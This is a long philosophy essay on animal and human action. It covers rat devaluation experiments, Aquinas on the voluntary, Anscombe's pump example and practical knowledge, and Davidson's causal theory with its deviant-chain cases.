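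### A rat that no longer wants its reward

Psychologists have applied this kind of test to rats pressing levers for food. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike put cats in boxes that they could open by actions such as pulling a string. The cats clawed and bit at everything until they happened to do the right thing, and over many trials they escaped faster. Blaisdell (2017) explains in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* that Thorndike concluded the cats did not understand how their behaviour was connected with its result. In his view, a good result merely strengthened the link between being in the box and pulling the string. If this is right, a rat presses a lever because it is in a place where pressing has brought food before, not in order to get food.

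Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this explanation in two experiments. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received another food that did not depend on pressing. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food they had pressed for and a control group an aversion to the other food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the rats had worked for sucrose pellets, and the experimenters created the aversion by injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill.

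Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered nothing. In both experiments, the control rats pressed more than the rats that had come to dislike the food they once got from the lever. Because no food arrived, the rats could not have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. The control rats had also pressed for food and acquired an aversion, which later tests confirmed was about equally strong, but it was to a food that pressing had not brought them. On Thorndike's explanation, this difference should not have affected how much the rats pressed, since nothing had weakened the link between the box and the pressing.

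Blaisdell describes a more exact version that Colwill and Rescorla ran in 1985. Each rat learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action brought food pellets and the other a sugar solution. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with illness. Afterward, the rats did less of the action that had produced that food and went on doing the other. A rat that was simply unwell, or had lost interest in food, would have done less of both.

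Dickinson wrote in 1985 that the rat's pressing seemed to be "controlled by knowledge about the relation between the action and the goal". Aquinas denied that animals have this knowledge. He could answer that a rat uses the relation between pressing and food without being able to think about it, much as a child can speak grammatically without knowing any grammar. But this answer changes his definition, because in question 6 imperfect knowledge of an end excludes any knowledge of how the act is related to the end, and the rats appear to have some. The experiments did not test whether a rat can judge its own judgements, so they do not bear on the claim in the *Disputed Questions*.

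Other experiments suggest that a rat's knowledge of its goal is more limited than a person's. Someone who has been ill after eating oysters can decide to avoid the oyster bar without tasting another. In experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then had an injection that made them ill. They pressed less afterwards only if they had tasted the solution again before the test and found it unpleasant. Blaisdell argues that some early experiments found no effect because the rats had no such second taste. However, Rescorla found an effect without it.

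Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might depend on how close an action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to do two things in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Eight rats had the injection immediately after the session, and the other eight had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately did the second action less than the others, but did the first just as often. In another experiment, rats did the first action less if they had tasted the solution again. So a rat may cut back on the last step towards a reward before it cuts back on the earlier ones.

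### When the rat keeps pressing anyway

The rats in these experiments did not stop pressing altogether. The lecture slides *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* quote Dickinson's later explanation that some of the pressing was habit, of the kind Thorndike had described. The slides conclude that a single action can result from two processes at once, only one of which depends on what the animal now wants.

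*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that rats free to press throughout long sessions can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. They then keep pressing at the usual rate even after acquiring an aversion to the food, which they would refuse if offered. But Bouton's group trained other rats to press only while a 30-second tone was on, and these rats, which earned food in only about half of the tones, still took account of its value after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. When rats earned food in every tone, a habit did form. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once they can be sure of the reward.

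Two rats can therefore make the same movement for different reasons. A rat that presses the lever because it wants the food meets Aquinas's definition of the voluntary, since its apprehension of the food helps move it. It is less clear whether a rat that presses from habit meets the definition. The movement still starts in the animal, and the rat has to perceive the lever, but an idea of the food no longer guides the movement. People sometimes act from habit in the same way. Blaisdell mentions that after moving an armchair, a person may go to sit in the corner where it used to be. But a person who finds the corner empty can say what he was trying to do.

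### Planning for tomorrow's breakfast

Storing food for the next day is a greater achievement than pressing a lever for food that one wants now. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues published an experiment with western scrub-jays, birds that hide food and come back for it. The jays woke up on some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and on others in a room where they got none. One evening the experimenters unexpectedly gave them nuts that they could hide in either room, and the jays hid more in the room without breakfast. In another experiment the jays always got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog food in the other, and they tended to hide each food in the room where they did not get it for breakfast.

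If the jays were thinking of the next morning, they were connecting a means with an end that was not in front of them. Aquinas's sheep does not do this, since it moves at once towards or away from what it perceives. But a bird with an inherited tendency to spread each kind of food around would hide nuts in the same places without thinking of the next morning. Halina (2024), in *Animal Minds*, finds that evidence from research on animal thinking often fits more than one hypothesis. Heyes and Dickinson, who proposed criteria for attributing beliefs and desires to animals, claimed that these were useful in practice, not that they were logically conclusive. They accepted that nobody can test a single belief in isolation, because any attribution can be saved by changing other assumptions about the animal.

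### Whether thought requires language

Donald Davidson argued on more general grounds that animals have no beliefs. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog does not see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought it obviously right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked whether, if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He also asked whether the dog can believe anything about a tree without having many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

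These questions show that it is hard to say what the dog thinks. Davidson's main argument that it thinks nothing was separate. He argued that a creature cannot have a belief without the concept of a belief, and cannot have that concept without language. To support the first claim, he used the example of surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and then find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I realise that my belief was false, and that realisation is a belief about a belief. To support the second, he argued that creatures get the idea of a truth independent of what they think by talking with each other about things they both perceive. He admitted that he could not prove this was the only way to get it.

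Davidson's requirement resembles Aquinas's but applies much more widely. Aquinas said that a creature must be able to judge its own judgements to be free, whereas Davidson said that it must have thoughts about its thoughts to have any thoughts at all. If Davidson is right, the sheep never judged that the wolf was dangerous. In 1637, Descartes had also argued from animals' lack of language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains that he seems to have been denying them occurrent thoughts, meaning those before the mind at a particular moment. Davidson's conclusion also covers standing beliefs, such as a dog's apparent belief that its bowl is in the kitchen.

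The example of surprise is open to question. In an experiment from the psychologist Edward Tolman's laboratory, which Blaisdell also describes, rats ran through a maze for bran mash nine times and on the tenth run found a sunflower seed, which they liked less. On the eleventh run they went more slowly than before, and more slowly than rats that had only ever found seeds. They seem to have expected the mash and responded when it was missing. To do that, a rat needs to compare what it expected with what it found, but it does not obviously need to think that it had been mistaken. Davidson could refuse to call this surprise, or to call the earlier expectation a belief, but he would then have to explain why the rats ran as they did.

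Hurley replies differently in *Making sense of animals*. She accepts that an animal's reasons must be coherent and that the animal must be able to get things wrong. But she argues that these conditions can hold within a limited area of its life, such as its dealings with other members of its group. The animal need not be able to combine everything it knows, as people can with concepts. On her view, a monkey could have a reason to avoid a rival without being able to use the same kind of reasoning about food.

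The experiments with two foods also help with Davidson's question about what exactly an animal has in mind. They show that a rat treats pellets and sugar solution as different goals, though not whether it thinks of the pellets as food from the laboratory. An attribution can be imprecise and still explain something. Even if Davidson were right about belief, the sheep's running could still be its own, since Aquinas requires only that the sheep apprehend the thing it moves towards or away from. Harry Frankfurt later held that even a spider can make its own movements.

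### Why nobody blames the dog

Aquinas held that animals can act voluntarily even though they deserve neither praise nor blame. John of Damascus had said that voluntary acts lead to praise and blame, but Aquinas answered that only perfectly voluntary acts do. A person is master of his acts because he can deliberate about them, and deliberation leaves him able to take either of two opposite courses. An animal cannot weigh one course against another, so it cannot be blamed for failing to do so.

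Old Testament law, however, punishes animals, including an ox that gores someone. Aquinas explained this without concluding that the ox had sinned. He said that the punishment falls on the owner, who loses his property, and that it also frightens other people or teaches them through its symbolism. He likewise explained the use of blows in training by what the animal will remember and fear. A man may have good reason to scold his dog for stealing a sausage, even if the dog could not have judged that it ought to leave it alone.

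People also often act without deliberating. A man who loses his temper and hits someone may have thought about it no more than an angry dog does. Aquinas does not excuse him for that, because the man, unlike the dog, could have stopped to think. A failure to think can be voluntary, like the helmsman's failure to steer.

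## A man pumping poisoned water, who knows what he is doing without looking

Unlike a dog, a man can usually tell you at once what he is doing, and can also say why. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Anscombe (1957) based an account of action on these two abilities. Her main example is a man working the handle of a pump.

The pump supplies drinking water to a house where a small group of party chiefs live with their families. They control a great state, are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. Somebody has contaminated the water source with a poison that builds up in the body and has no noticeable effects until it is too late for a cure. He calculates that good men will take power if the chiefs die, and he has explained this to the man at the pump.

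The man's arm is going up and down. He is pumping, filling the house's water supply and poisoning the people inside. He is also making the pump click in a curious rhythm and casting a shadow on a rockery, where from one spot it looks like a face. Anscombe asked which of these descriptions apply to what he is doing intentionally, and whether each describes a separate action.

### The question "Why?"

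Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, contrasts this sense with two others. Someone who says that the cafeteria is serving french fries can answer "Why?" with evidence, such as what the sign said. Someone who says that the lights went out can answer with a cause, such as a blown fuse. But when a man leaves a lecture, "Why?" is a request for his reason, and the answer may be that he needed more coffee. Anscombe identified this sense by the answers people give, including those that reject the question. She could not define it as a request for reasons for acting, because it is hard to explain what a reason for acting is without relying on the idea of intentional action.

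One such answer is "I did not know I was doing that." If the man at the pump had never noticed the shadow, he could say this when asked why he was casting it, but not when asked why he was pumping. An action is intentional only under a description, and his answer would show that what he is doing is not intentional under the description "casting a shadow", though it remains intentional under others, such as "pumping". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who may intentionally strike a man and unintentionally strike his father with a single blow.

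The question also does not apply to involuntary movements. Anscombe was partly trying to explain the word "involuntary", so she avoided relying on it and used the example of the spasm that people sometimes have as they drop off to sleep. They know about the spasm without observing it, but they do not know its cause in that way. A gasp at the hiss of a snake is harder to exclude, because the person can say what made him gasp, and she needed further tests for such cases. However, a man who says he is tapping on a table "for no particular reason" does not reject the question, because he accepts that he is tapping and that he might have had a reason. But if nobody ever gave any other answer, she thought, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

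The man says he is moving his arm because he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the water supply, and filling it to kill the people in the house. Anscombe called this series the A-D order. Each description depends on the one before it, since he fills the supply by pumping and pumps by moving his arm. Each later description also gives his intention in doing the earlier things. So the man performs one action with four descriptions, and his intention in the whole action is to poison the people in the house. The rhythm he beats out is not part of the series, because he does it for fun and it does nothing to fill the water supply.

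Suppose instead that the man knows about the poison but says that he did not care and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this is not the right kind of answer to "Why are you poisoning them?", so the series stops at filling the supply. A person can therefore know that he is doing something without doing it intentionally.

Anscombe suggested some ways to check what the man says about his intentions, since he might otherwise seem free to choose them afterwards. One could tell him that the poison is old and will not work, and see whether he minds. If he distracted somebody who was about to notice something odd in the water, he would need another explanation for that. These checks can fail, since he may hide his disappointment. Even if he is telling the truth about his intentions, he may still be to blame for deaths he knew he was causing.

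### Reasoning that ends in an act

Aristotle had described the same order, starting from the goal. In *On the Motion of Animals* he imagines somebody who needs a covering. A cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak. He must make what he needs, so he must make a cloak. If that requires doing something else first, he does that at once. Philosophers call this reasoning a practical syllogism, and Aristotle held that its conclusion is an action.

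The man at the pump could reason in the same way. He wants the chiefs dead. Poisoned water in the house would kill them, pumping would get it there, and moving the handle would work the pump. So he moves the handle. His reasoning goes from what he wants to what he can do immediately, which is the reverse of the order of the questions, which started with his arm.

Anscombe thought modern philosophers had misunderstood this kind of reasoning by treating it as a proof of what somebody ought to do. The man's premises show the point of moving the handle, but they don't prove that he ought to move it. Somebody who did not want the chiefs dead could agree with everything the man believes about water and pumps, and still leave the handle alone without making a mistake in logic.

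People rarely go through such steps in their heads, and Anscombe called it absurd to set them out in full as though they did. For her, the syllogism describes an order in what a person does, whether or not he reasoned beforehand. This answers the objection that most actions involve no reasoning. The order still needs a source, and in Anscombe's view it comes from the man's knowledge of what he is doing.

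Anscombe criticised Aristotle's argument for a single final end. If a man wants something, one can ask what is desirable about it, but once he has explained this, there is no point in asking again what it is for. Every chain of reasons therefore stops somewhere, but it does not follow that they all stop in the same place.

### Knowing with one's eyes shut

The man could say that he was pumping even if his eyes were shut. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation, and introduced it with the simpler example that people usually know whether their knees are bent without working it out from a tingle in the knee. Speaks argues that her account of intentional action needs this particular kind of knowledge. He imagines a patient who knows that her arm is moving in circles because she sees in a mirror that a machine is moving it. It would make no sense to ask for her reason for moving it.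 The requirement also excludes the woman who knows that she is digesting her lunch, since she learned about digestion from other people.

Speaks doubts that such knowledge is sufficient for intentional action, or always necessary for it. A drunk man may feel himself falling, and feel that dizziness is making him fall, without falling intentionally. People who deceive themselves may act intentionally but be wrong about why.

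It is also unclear how the man could know without looking that he is filling the water supply, since he cannot see the pipe that carries the water. Anscombe rejected the view that he knows only what he is trying to do and has to look to find out what is happening. When a woman says that she is opening the window, she is talking about something that anyone in the room can see. If her real action were a private event that took place even when the window stayed shut, it would be a mystery how people ever did anything in the world.

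Anscombe accepted that the man relies on things he has learned by observation, such as where the pipe leads and what the poison does. But she held that once he knows these things, he does not have to observe anything to know that he is poisoning the household.

### The shopper and the detective

To explain this knowledge, Anscombe imagined a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his list and should correct it. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, so he cannot fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. Anscombe took from Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, the remark that a mistake like this is in the performance and not in the judgement. A man makes the same sort of mistake if he tells himself that he is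 pressing Button A but presses Button B.

Anscombe complained that modern philosophers think of all knowledge as like the detective's list, which has to match facts that are already there. She thought that a person's knowledge of his own intentional actions is more like the shopper's list. Following ancient and medieval writers, she called this kind of knowledge practical and the detective's kind speculative.

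The comparison leaves it unclear whether the man at the pump can be wrong about what he is doing. In one version of the case, a hole in the pipe round the corner keeps the water from reaching the house. The man says he is filling the supply, but he is not. Anscombe sometimes wrote as if an agent's knowledge would be the same whether or not he succeeded. Schwenkler (2015), in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, argues that Anscombe cannot have meant this, because nobody can know what is not so, and she says elsewhere that the man's statement is untrue. The man's mistake is in the performance, since he would respond to it by mending the pipe, but he also falsely believes that he is filling the supply.

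### "The cause of what it understands"

Anscombe took from Aquinas the idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas speculative knowledge comes from the things known. According to Schwenkler, medieval writers developed this idea mainly to explain how God knows the world. God knows creatures as their maker, not by observing them. Aquinas compared this with an architect's knowledge of a house. The house depends on what the architect knows, while visitors get their knowledge from the house.

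Aquinas held that knowledge can be practical only if it concerns something the knower can bring about. It is fully practical if he is also thinking about how to do it and intends to do it. If a builder works out how to construct a house purely out of interest, his knowledge is partly practical, because he is thinking about how to build something, and partly speculative, because he does not intend to build it.

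Aristotle used the word "cause" in several senses, which may make it seem less odd that knowing what one is doing could cause one to do it. The efficient cause of a thing is what produces it, as a carpenter produces a table. Its formal cause is what makes it the kind of thing it is, as the arrangement of the wood makes it a table rather than a pile of planks. Thomas Hobbes treated thought as an efficient cause of action, since he believed that all voluntary motion begins in the imagination.

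Schwenkler interprets practical knowledge as a formal cause. He imagines a woman named Vashti cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Somebody making an omelette for lunch could make exactly the same movements. Vashti is making a soufflé partly because she understands herself to be making one, and this understanding makes cracking the egg a means to the soufflé. Anscombe compared actions to writing on a blackboard, where the chalk marks form a sentence only because they have a meaning.

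But formal causation does not seem to be enough. Anscombe recalled an example of Wittgenstein's in which leaves blown about by the wind say, "Now I'll go this way." Schwenkler argues that even if the leaves also thought of each movement as a means to some end, they would not be acting, because they would go wherever the wind took them, whatever they thought. The shopper's knowledge, by contrast, affects what he does. If he notices that he has picked up margarine, he puts it down and looks for butter. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on this part of Anscombe's book, argues that she meant an agent's knowledge to be both the formal and the efficient cause of the act. This would bring her closer to Davidson, who explained intentional action by the mental states that cause it.

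### Knowing the end and knowing the act

Aquinas required an agent to know the end of a movement, but Anscombe required the agent to know the act itself, under every description that makes it intentional. The daughters of Pelias could therefore answer her question by saying that they did not know they were killing their father, whereas Aquinas could classify their act only by bringing in the circumstances.

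Anscombe's requirement is close to what Aquinas called perfect knowledge of an end. The woman walking to the well has such knowledge and could also answer the question "Why?" But Anscombe distinguished "intentional" from "voluntary". She describes a man who enjoys sliding down a bank from the moment someone pushes him. She calls the slide voluntary, because he consents to it, but not intentional. Aquinas would agree that nobody is forcing the man, but by Aquinas's definition the slide is not voluntary, because it did not start in the man.

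Animals are a harder case for Anscombe than for Aquinas. A sheep cannot say why it is running, or that it did not know it was running. If an agent must be able to express its practical knowledge, no animal acts intentionally. Anscombe did not draw this conclusion. She discussed intention in animals together with her claim that the word "intentional" relates to a form of description of events, and people can describe a cat's hunting in this form even though the cat cannot say what it is doing.

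Some of the rats in Balleine's experiments pulled a chain and then pressed a lever to get sugar solution, which looks like a short A-D order. It is less clear what would count as a rat's practical knowledge. It might be whatever keeps the rat's movements directed at the sugar, but that could be much less than a person has, since the rat might not think of pulling the chain as a means to anything. Aquinas's imperfect knowledge of the end avoids this problem.

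### Ten carbon copies

Davidson raised the best-known objection to Anscombe. In his example, a man writes on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon paper, pressing hard to make ten legible copies at once. He does not know whether the writing is reaching the bottom sheet, and he has no confidence that it is. Davidson said that if it is, the man is certainly making ten copies intentionally. Kirley recalls in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* that for many years the consensus was that such cases refuted Anscombe's claim.

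Some of Anscombe's defenders reply that the claim is about what a person is doing, not what he has done. Piñeros Glasscock (2020), in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, illustrates the difference with a stone, which can be rolling to the bottom of a hill even if somebody stops it halfway. Similarly, a man can know that he is making ten copies before he knows whether he will end up with ten. Michael Thompson pointed out that someone making copies ordinarily checks the sheets after writing. If only six are legible, he writes again to make the rest, and he is making ten copies the whole time. Ozaltun, in an essay on section 45 of Anscombe's book, remarks that Thompson's defence makes the thesis more modest, because it limits what the agent knows to unfinished activity.

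The reply does not help with a man who has only one chance. Thompson compared him to someone who buys a lottery ticket to win, and Will Small suggested that he can only hope to make ten copies. Most people may disagree with them. In surveys Piñeros Glasscock ran, people generally said that agents in such cases act intentionally but without knowledge, although he does not readily share that intuition.

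Luck can stop an act from being intentional. *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity* (Beddor and Pavese, 2021) discusses a man who types ten digits at random and happens to enter the code that stops a nuclear reactor from exploding. He did not enter the correct code intentionally. The copier with one chance has some skill at pressing hard, so he is somewhere between this man and a copier who can check his work. Schwenkler thinks an act can be intentional even if it is less reliable than a belief must be to count as knowledge. If he is right, a moderately skilled copier could make ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was doing so.

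Other philosophers have weakened the requirement. Davidson thought that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description, and the copier knows that he is writing. David Velleman required belief instead of knowledge, and Kieran Setiya came to require only an increase in confidence. Setiya had also suggested that a person who acts intentionally must be doing something in the belief that he is doing it. Speaks accepts this but points out that we cannot use it to determine under which descriptions an action is intentional. Davidson's man at the light switch meets the condition because he believes that he is flipping the switch, but Anscombe wanted a test that would also show that he does not warn the burglar intentionally.

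Sarah Paul's counterexample is a driver who signals left out of habit without realising it. In Paul's version, the driver could find out only by looking at the dashboard, which counts against saying that she knows it unconsciously. The driver resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever from habit. Anscombe's defenders could say that the signalling is the driver's own doing but is not intentional.

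### Sisyphus and the dirty water

Piñeros Glasscock adapts an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson to object to the principle that anyone who does something intentionally knows that he is doing it intentionally. His objection does not depend on what people would say about unusual cases.

In his example, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from the river Acheron. The water is clean at noon but gradually gets dirtier, and by midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Sisyphus pays full attention as he mops. He is sure at noon that he is cleaning the floors and sure at midnight that he is not. The argument divides the time between noon and midnight into milliseconds.

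1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. By the principle, he knows that he is.
3. He cannot tell one millisecond from the next. If he were cleaning the floors at one and not at the next, his belief that he was cleaning them would be true only by luck, and so would not be knowledge. So if he knows at any millisecond that he is cleaning the floors, he is still cleaning them at the next.
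4. By the principle, he then knows at the next millisecond that he is cleaning them, and the reasoning can start again.
5. After enough repetitions, it follows that he is cleaning the floors at midnight, which is false.

If the third step is right, the principle must be wrong. Piñeros Glasscock supports that step with a standard example from the theory of knowledge. A man in a field full of fake barns happens to point at the only real one and says it is a barn. He is right, but he does not know that it is a barn, because he could easily have pointed at a fake.

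Piñeros Glasscock argues that people can be right about their actions merely by luck, even though those actions, unlike barns, depend on what they intend. The argument uses Anscombe's example of a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting any reports. Anscombe said that he has practical knowledge of what his workers are doing. But suppose that only the electrician follows his orders perfectly. The man is then right about the wiring only because he is lucky to have that electrician. Sisyphus's intentions likewise do not determine how dirty the water is.

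Beddor and Pavese accept that the argument refutes the principle, but they defend a weaker one. On their view, to clean the floors intentionally, Sisyphus must know that he is cleaning them, but he need not know that he is doing so intentionally. The third step then shows that he is still cleaning the floors a millisecond later, but not that he is still doing so intentionally, so the reasoning cannot start again. There is a last moment at which he cleans the floors intentionally, because just after it he no longer knows that he is cleaning them, though he still is.

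This solution fails if Anscombe was right that people can do some things, such as greeting someone, only intentionally. A person who is still greeting people would then still be doing it intentionally, and the argument would work again. Beddor and Pavese therefore deny that there are any such acts. They imagine a traveller whose taxi driver has tricked him into thinking that local people greet one another by waving the left hand, when they use the right. The traveller confuses his left with his right and waves correctly by accident. Beddor and Pavese say that he greets his acquaintance, but not intentionally. One could also say that he greets her intentionally and is merely lucky in how he does it, in which case the solution fails.

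Piñeros Glasscock also applies his method to Davidson's weaker requirement. A blindfolded volunteer keeps trying to move a finger while a drug slowly paralyses it. For a time she is still moving it without knowing that she is, and it is hard to find a simpler description of her act that she could know instead. He concludes that people can act intentionally without knowing what they are doing. But he suggests that the will may still have the function of producing practical knowledge. Sight has the function of giving us knowledge of our surroundings, even though someone may see a real barn among fakes without knowing that it is one. His argument also does not show that anyone acts in complete ignorance. Sisyphus knows at noon what he is doing, and his knowledge fails only as the water approaches the point where it stops cleaning.

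### A gauge on the water tank

Schwenkler questions a different part of Anscombe's account, her claim that people never know by observation what they are doing intentionally. He thinks this makes human agents too much like God. In Aquinas's theology, God creates matter as well as form, whereas a man at a pump depends on pipes he did not create. Suppose someone tells the man that the pipe often breaks and gives him a gauge that shows how much poison is in the house's water. He pumps, sees the reading go up and so knows that he is poisoning the supply. Schwenkler argues that without the gauge, the man could still be poisoning it intentionally if the pipe happened to be working, but he would not know that he was.

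Anscombe would say that the man knows without observation what he is doing, and knows speculatively, from the gauge, what is happening to the water. Schwenkler replies that the man cannot know he is filling the tank unless he knows that water is reaching it. Kevin Falvey had suggested that perception can help an agent without being his evidence. A mathematician uses her eyes to follow a written proof, but the proof does not depend on any premise about marks on paper. The man at the pump, however, would point to the gauge if someone asked how he knew he was filling the tank. The gauge shows him what he is doing at that moment as well as what he has already done.

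In Schwenkler's view, the man's knowledge is still practical, because he uses it to keep his action on course. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* identifies practical knowledge with knowledge without observation, so separating the two is open to dispute. But the separation explains why two things the man sees from the pump matter to him in different ways. He would look for a leak if the gauge reading stopped rising, but he would go on pumping if a cloud came over and the face on the rockery disappeared.

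## A climber whose wish makes him loosen the rope

The man at the pump can say why he is pumping, but he may also have reasons he isn't acting on. He might want the chiefs dead and also want his wages, yet pump only for the wages. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the act. The modern causal theory of action comes largely from this paper. It holds that a movement is an intentional action because suitable mental states cause it in the right way. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They would have denied that a man's decision to propose marriage caused him to kneel, even if he knelt because he had decided to propose.

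### Two reasons to visit the barber

A person who does something for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind, and believes what he is doing is an act of that kind. Davidson called this pair a primary reason in his 1963 paper, which is reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). The attitude can be a moral principle or a passing whim. A man may even want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

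The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get both there. Either reason would make sense of his trip, but suppose he went only for the haircut. Davidson explains this by saying that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not. Philosophers call the task of explaining the difference in any other way "Davidson's challenge."

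People can also be wrong about which of their reasons moved them. In another of Davidson's examples, somebody poisons Charles, wanting to save him pain but also wanting him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely but mistakenly name the kinder motive. This is hard to explain if a reason only shows an act in a favourable light, since both motives do that.

Some philosophers answer the challenge without mentioning causes. They hold that giving a reason for an act means stating its purpose, and that we can identify the purpose by asking what the person would have done if things had been different. In an example from Löhrer and Sehon, Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. Her purpose was health if she would still have eaten it had it tasted bad, but would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy. This test can fail when the person has a backup reason. If Larry would have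 gone to Gus for the soda had he not wanted a haircut, he would have made the trip either way, but he still went for the haircut.

### Whether a reason can be a cause

A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was answering, discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden accepted Hume's view that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. But nobody signals a turn intentionally without wanting or intending to signal, so Melden concluded that the want is too closely connected with the act to be its cause.

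Davidson replied that logical connections depend on how we describe events, but causation does not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the burn and the exposure to the sun are still two different things. Similarly, "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause. Wanting to do something also doesn't logically guarantee doing it, since a man can want to turn on a light and not do it.

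Melden also challenged his opponents to name a mental event that occurs whenever someone raises an arm intentionally, and only then. Davidson admitted that no such event exists, but said that bridge collapses have no single common cause either. In the driver's case, the mental event was noticing that his turn was coming up.

A further objection was that causes fall under general laws, and nobody knows a law that predicts what people with certain desires will do. Davidson imagined a hurricane, reported on page 5 of one newspaper, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of another. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on page 5. Any law that covers the two events will describe them in other terms. In the same way, a desire might cause an act under a law of physics or neurology that does not mention desires.

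Melden thought that the circumstances explained the driver's movement. The driver was approaching a turn and knew that he ought to signal and how to do it, so raising his arm was signalling. Davidson objected that this does not explain why the driver raised his arm, because a driver with the same knowledge in the same circumstances could have raised his arm to wave to a friend.

### The climber and the pigs

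On the full version of the causal theory, a movement is an intentional action if and only if it is caused by a desire and a belief that give the agent a reason for it. Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that in 1963 Davidson claimed only that every intentional action has such a cause, not that every movement with such a cause is an intentional action. Davidson hoped to complete the definition later, but an example he gave in "Freedom to Act" (1973) made him despair of doing so.

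A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to get rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do so by loosening his hold. This so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. He had a reason to do it, and his reason caused it, but he neither chose to do it nor did it intentionally. Philosophers call such a route from a reason to a movement a deviant causal chain.

Adding another mental state to the causal chain does not help. Davidson considered requiring that the climber's belief and desire first cause him to want to loosen his hold, but that want could unnerve him too, and so could an intention. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd 2021) describes Alfred Mele's example of a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over.

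Davidson also used an example from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone, meaning to kill him, and misses. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Here too, the man's reason caused the result he wanted, but it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

The gunman did at least fire the gun intentionally. His reason caused his finger to move in the ordinary way, and the causal chain became unusual only after the shot. In the climber's case, the chain goes wrong inside him, before his hands move, so he did not loosen his hold intentionally under any description. His case is therefore about what makes a movement an action at all, rather than which results of an action are intentional, as in the case of the gunman and the pigs.

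### Attempts to exclude the climber

David Armstrong proposed that the chain of events must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning. Mele and Paul Moser similarly required in 1994 that an agent follow a plan. This requirement explains the case of the pigs, since the gunman's plan did not include a stampede. But Di Nucci argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that one can always invent an accident that fits a more detailed plan. In his example, Ian plans the exact path of a bullet through Jen's forehead, and the bullet follows it, but only because an invisible superhero takes control of the bullet halfway. Di Nucci says that Ian did not kill Jen intentionally, because he did not control the shot. Mele and Moser's full definition also mentions reliable control over success, so it may exclude Ian's case, but only because he lacked control.

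The climber could also match a plan by accident. Suppose he plans to open his fingers one after another, and nervousness makes them open in that order. He still has not let go intentionally. One could say that his hands matched his plan without his following it, but then one must explain what following a plan involves.

Mele suggested in 1992 that an intention must be the proximate cause of the movement, with nothing in between. This condition excludes the climber, because his nervousness comes between his wish and the loosening of his hands. But when anyone raises an arm, muscles contract before the arm goes up, so strictly speaking the condition would exclude ordinary actions too. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a weaker condition, which excludes only cases where another action by the agent comes in between. For example, a woman who uses her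 right arm to push her paralysed left arm does not directly control the left one. This weaker condition does not exclude the climber, because becoming nervous is not an action.

Some philosophers hold that the act of moving one's hand begins inside the agent, before the muscles contract. An intention could then be the act's immediate cause, whereas the climber's nervousness would again come between his wish and the loosening of his grip. But philosophers dispute where actions begin, and this answer would not cover every version of the case. If the wish disturbed the climber's control of his hands directly, without first making him nervous, he still would not have let go intentionally.

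Other causalists, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances or to what the agent is trying to do. A climber letting go on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would try something else if he realised that a safety latch attached the rope to his hips. The nervous climber's hands would not adjust in these ways. However, some actions happen too fast for adjustment, such as a frog catching a fly with its tongue, which Kelley mentions in *A Control Theory of Action*.

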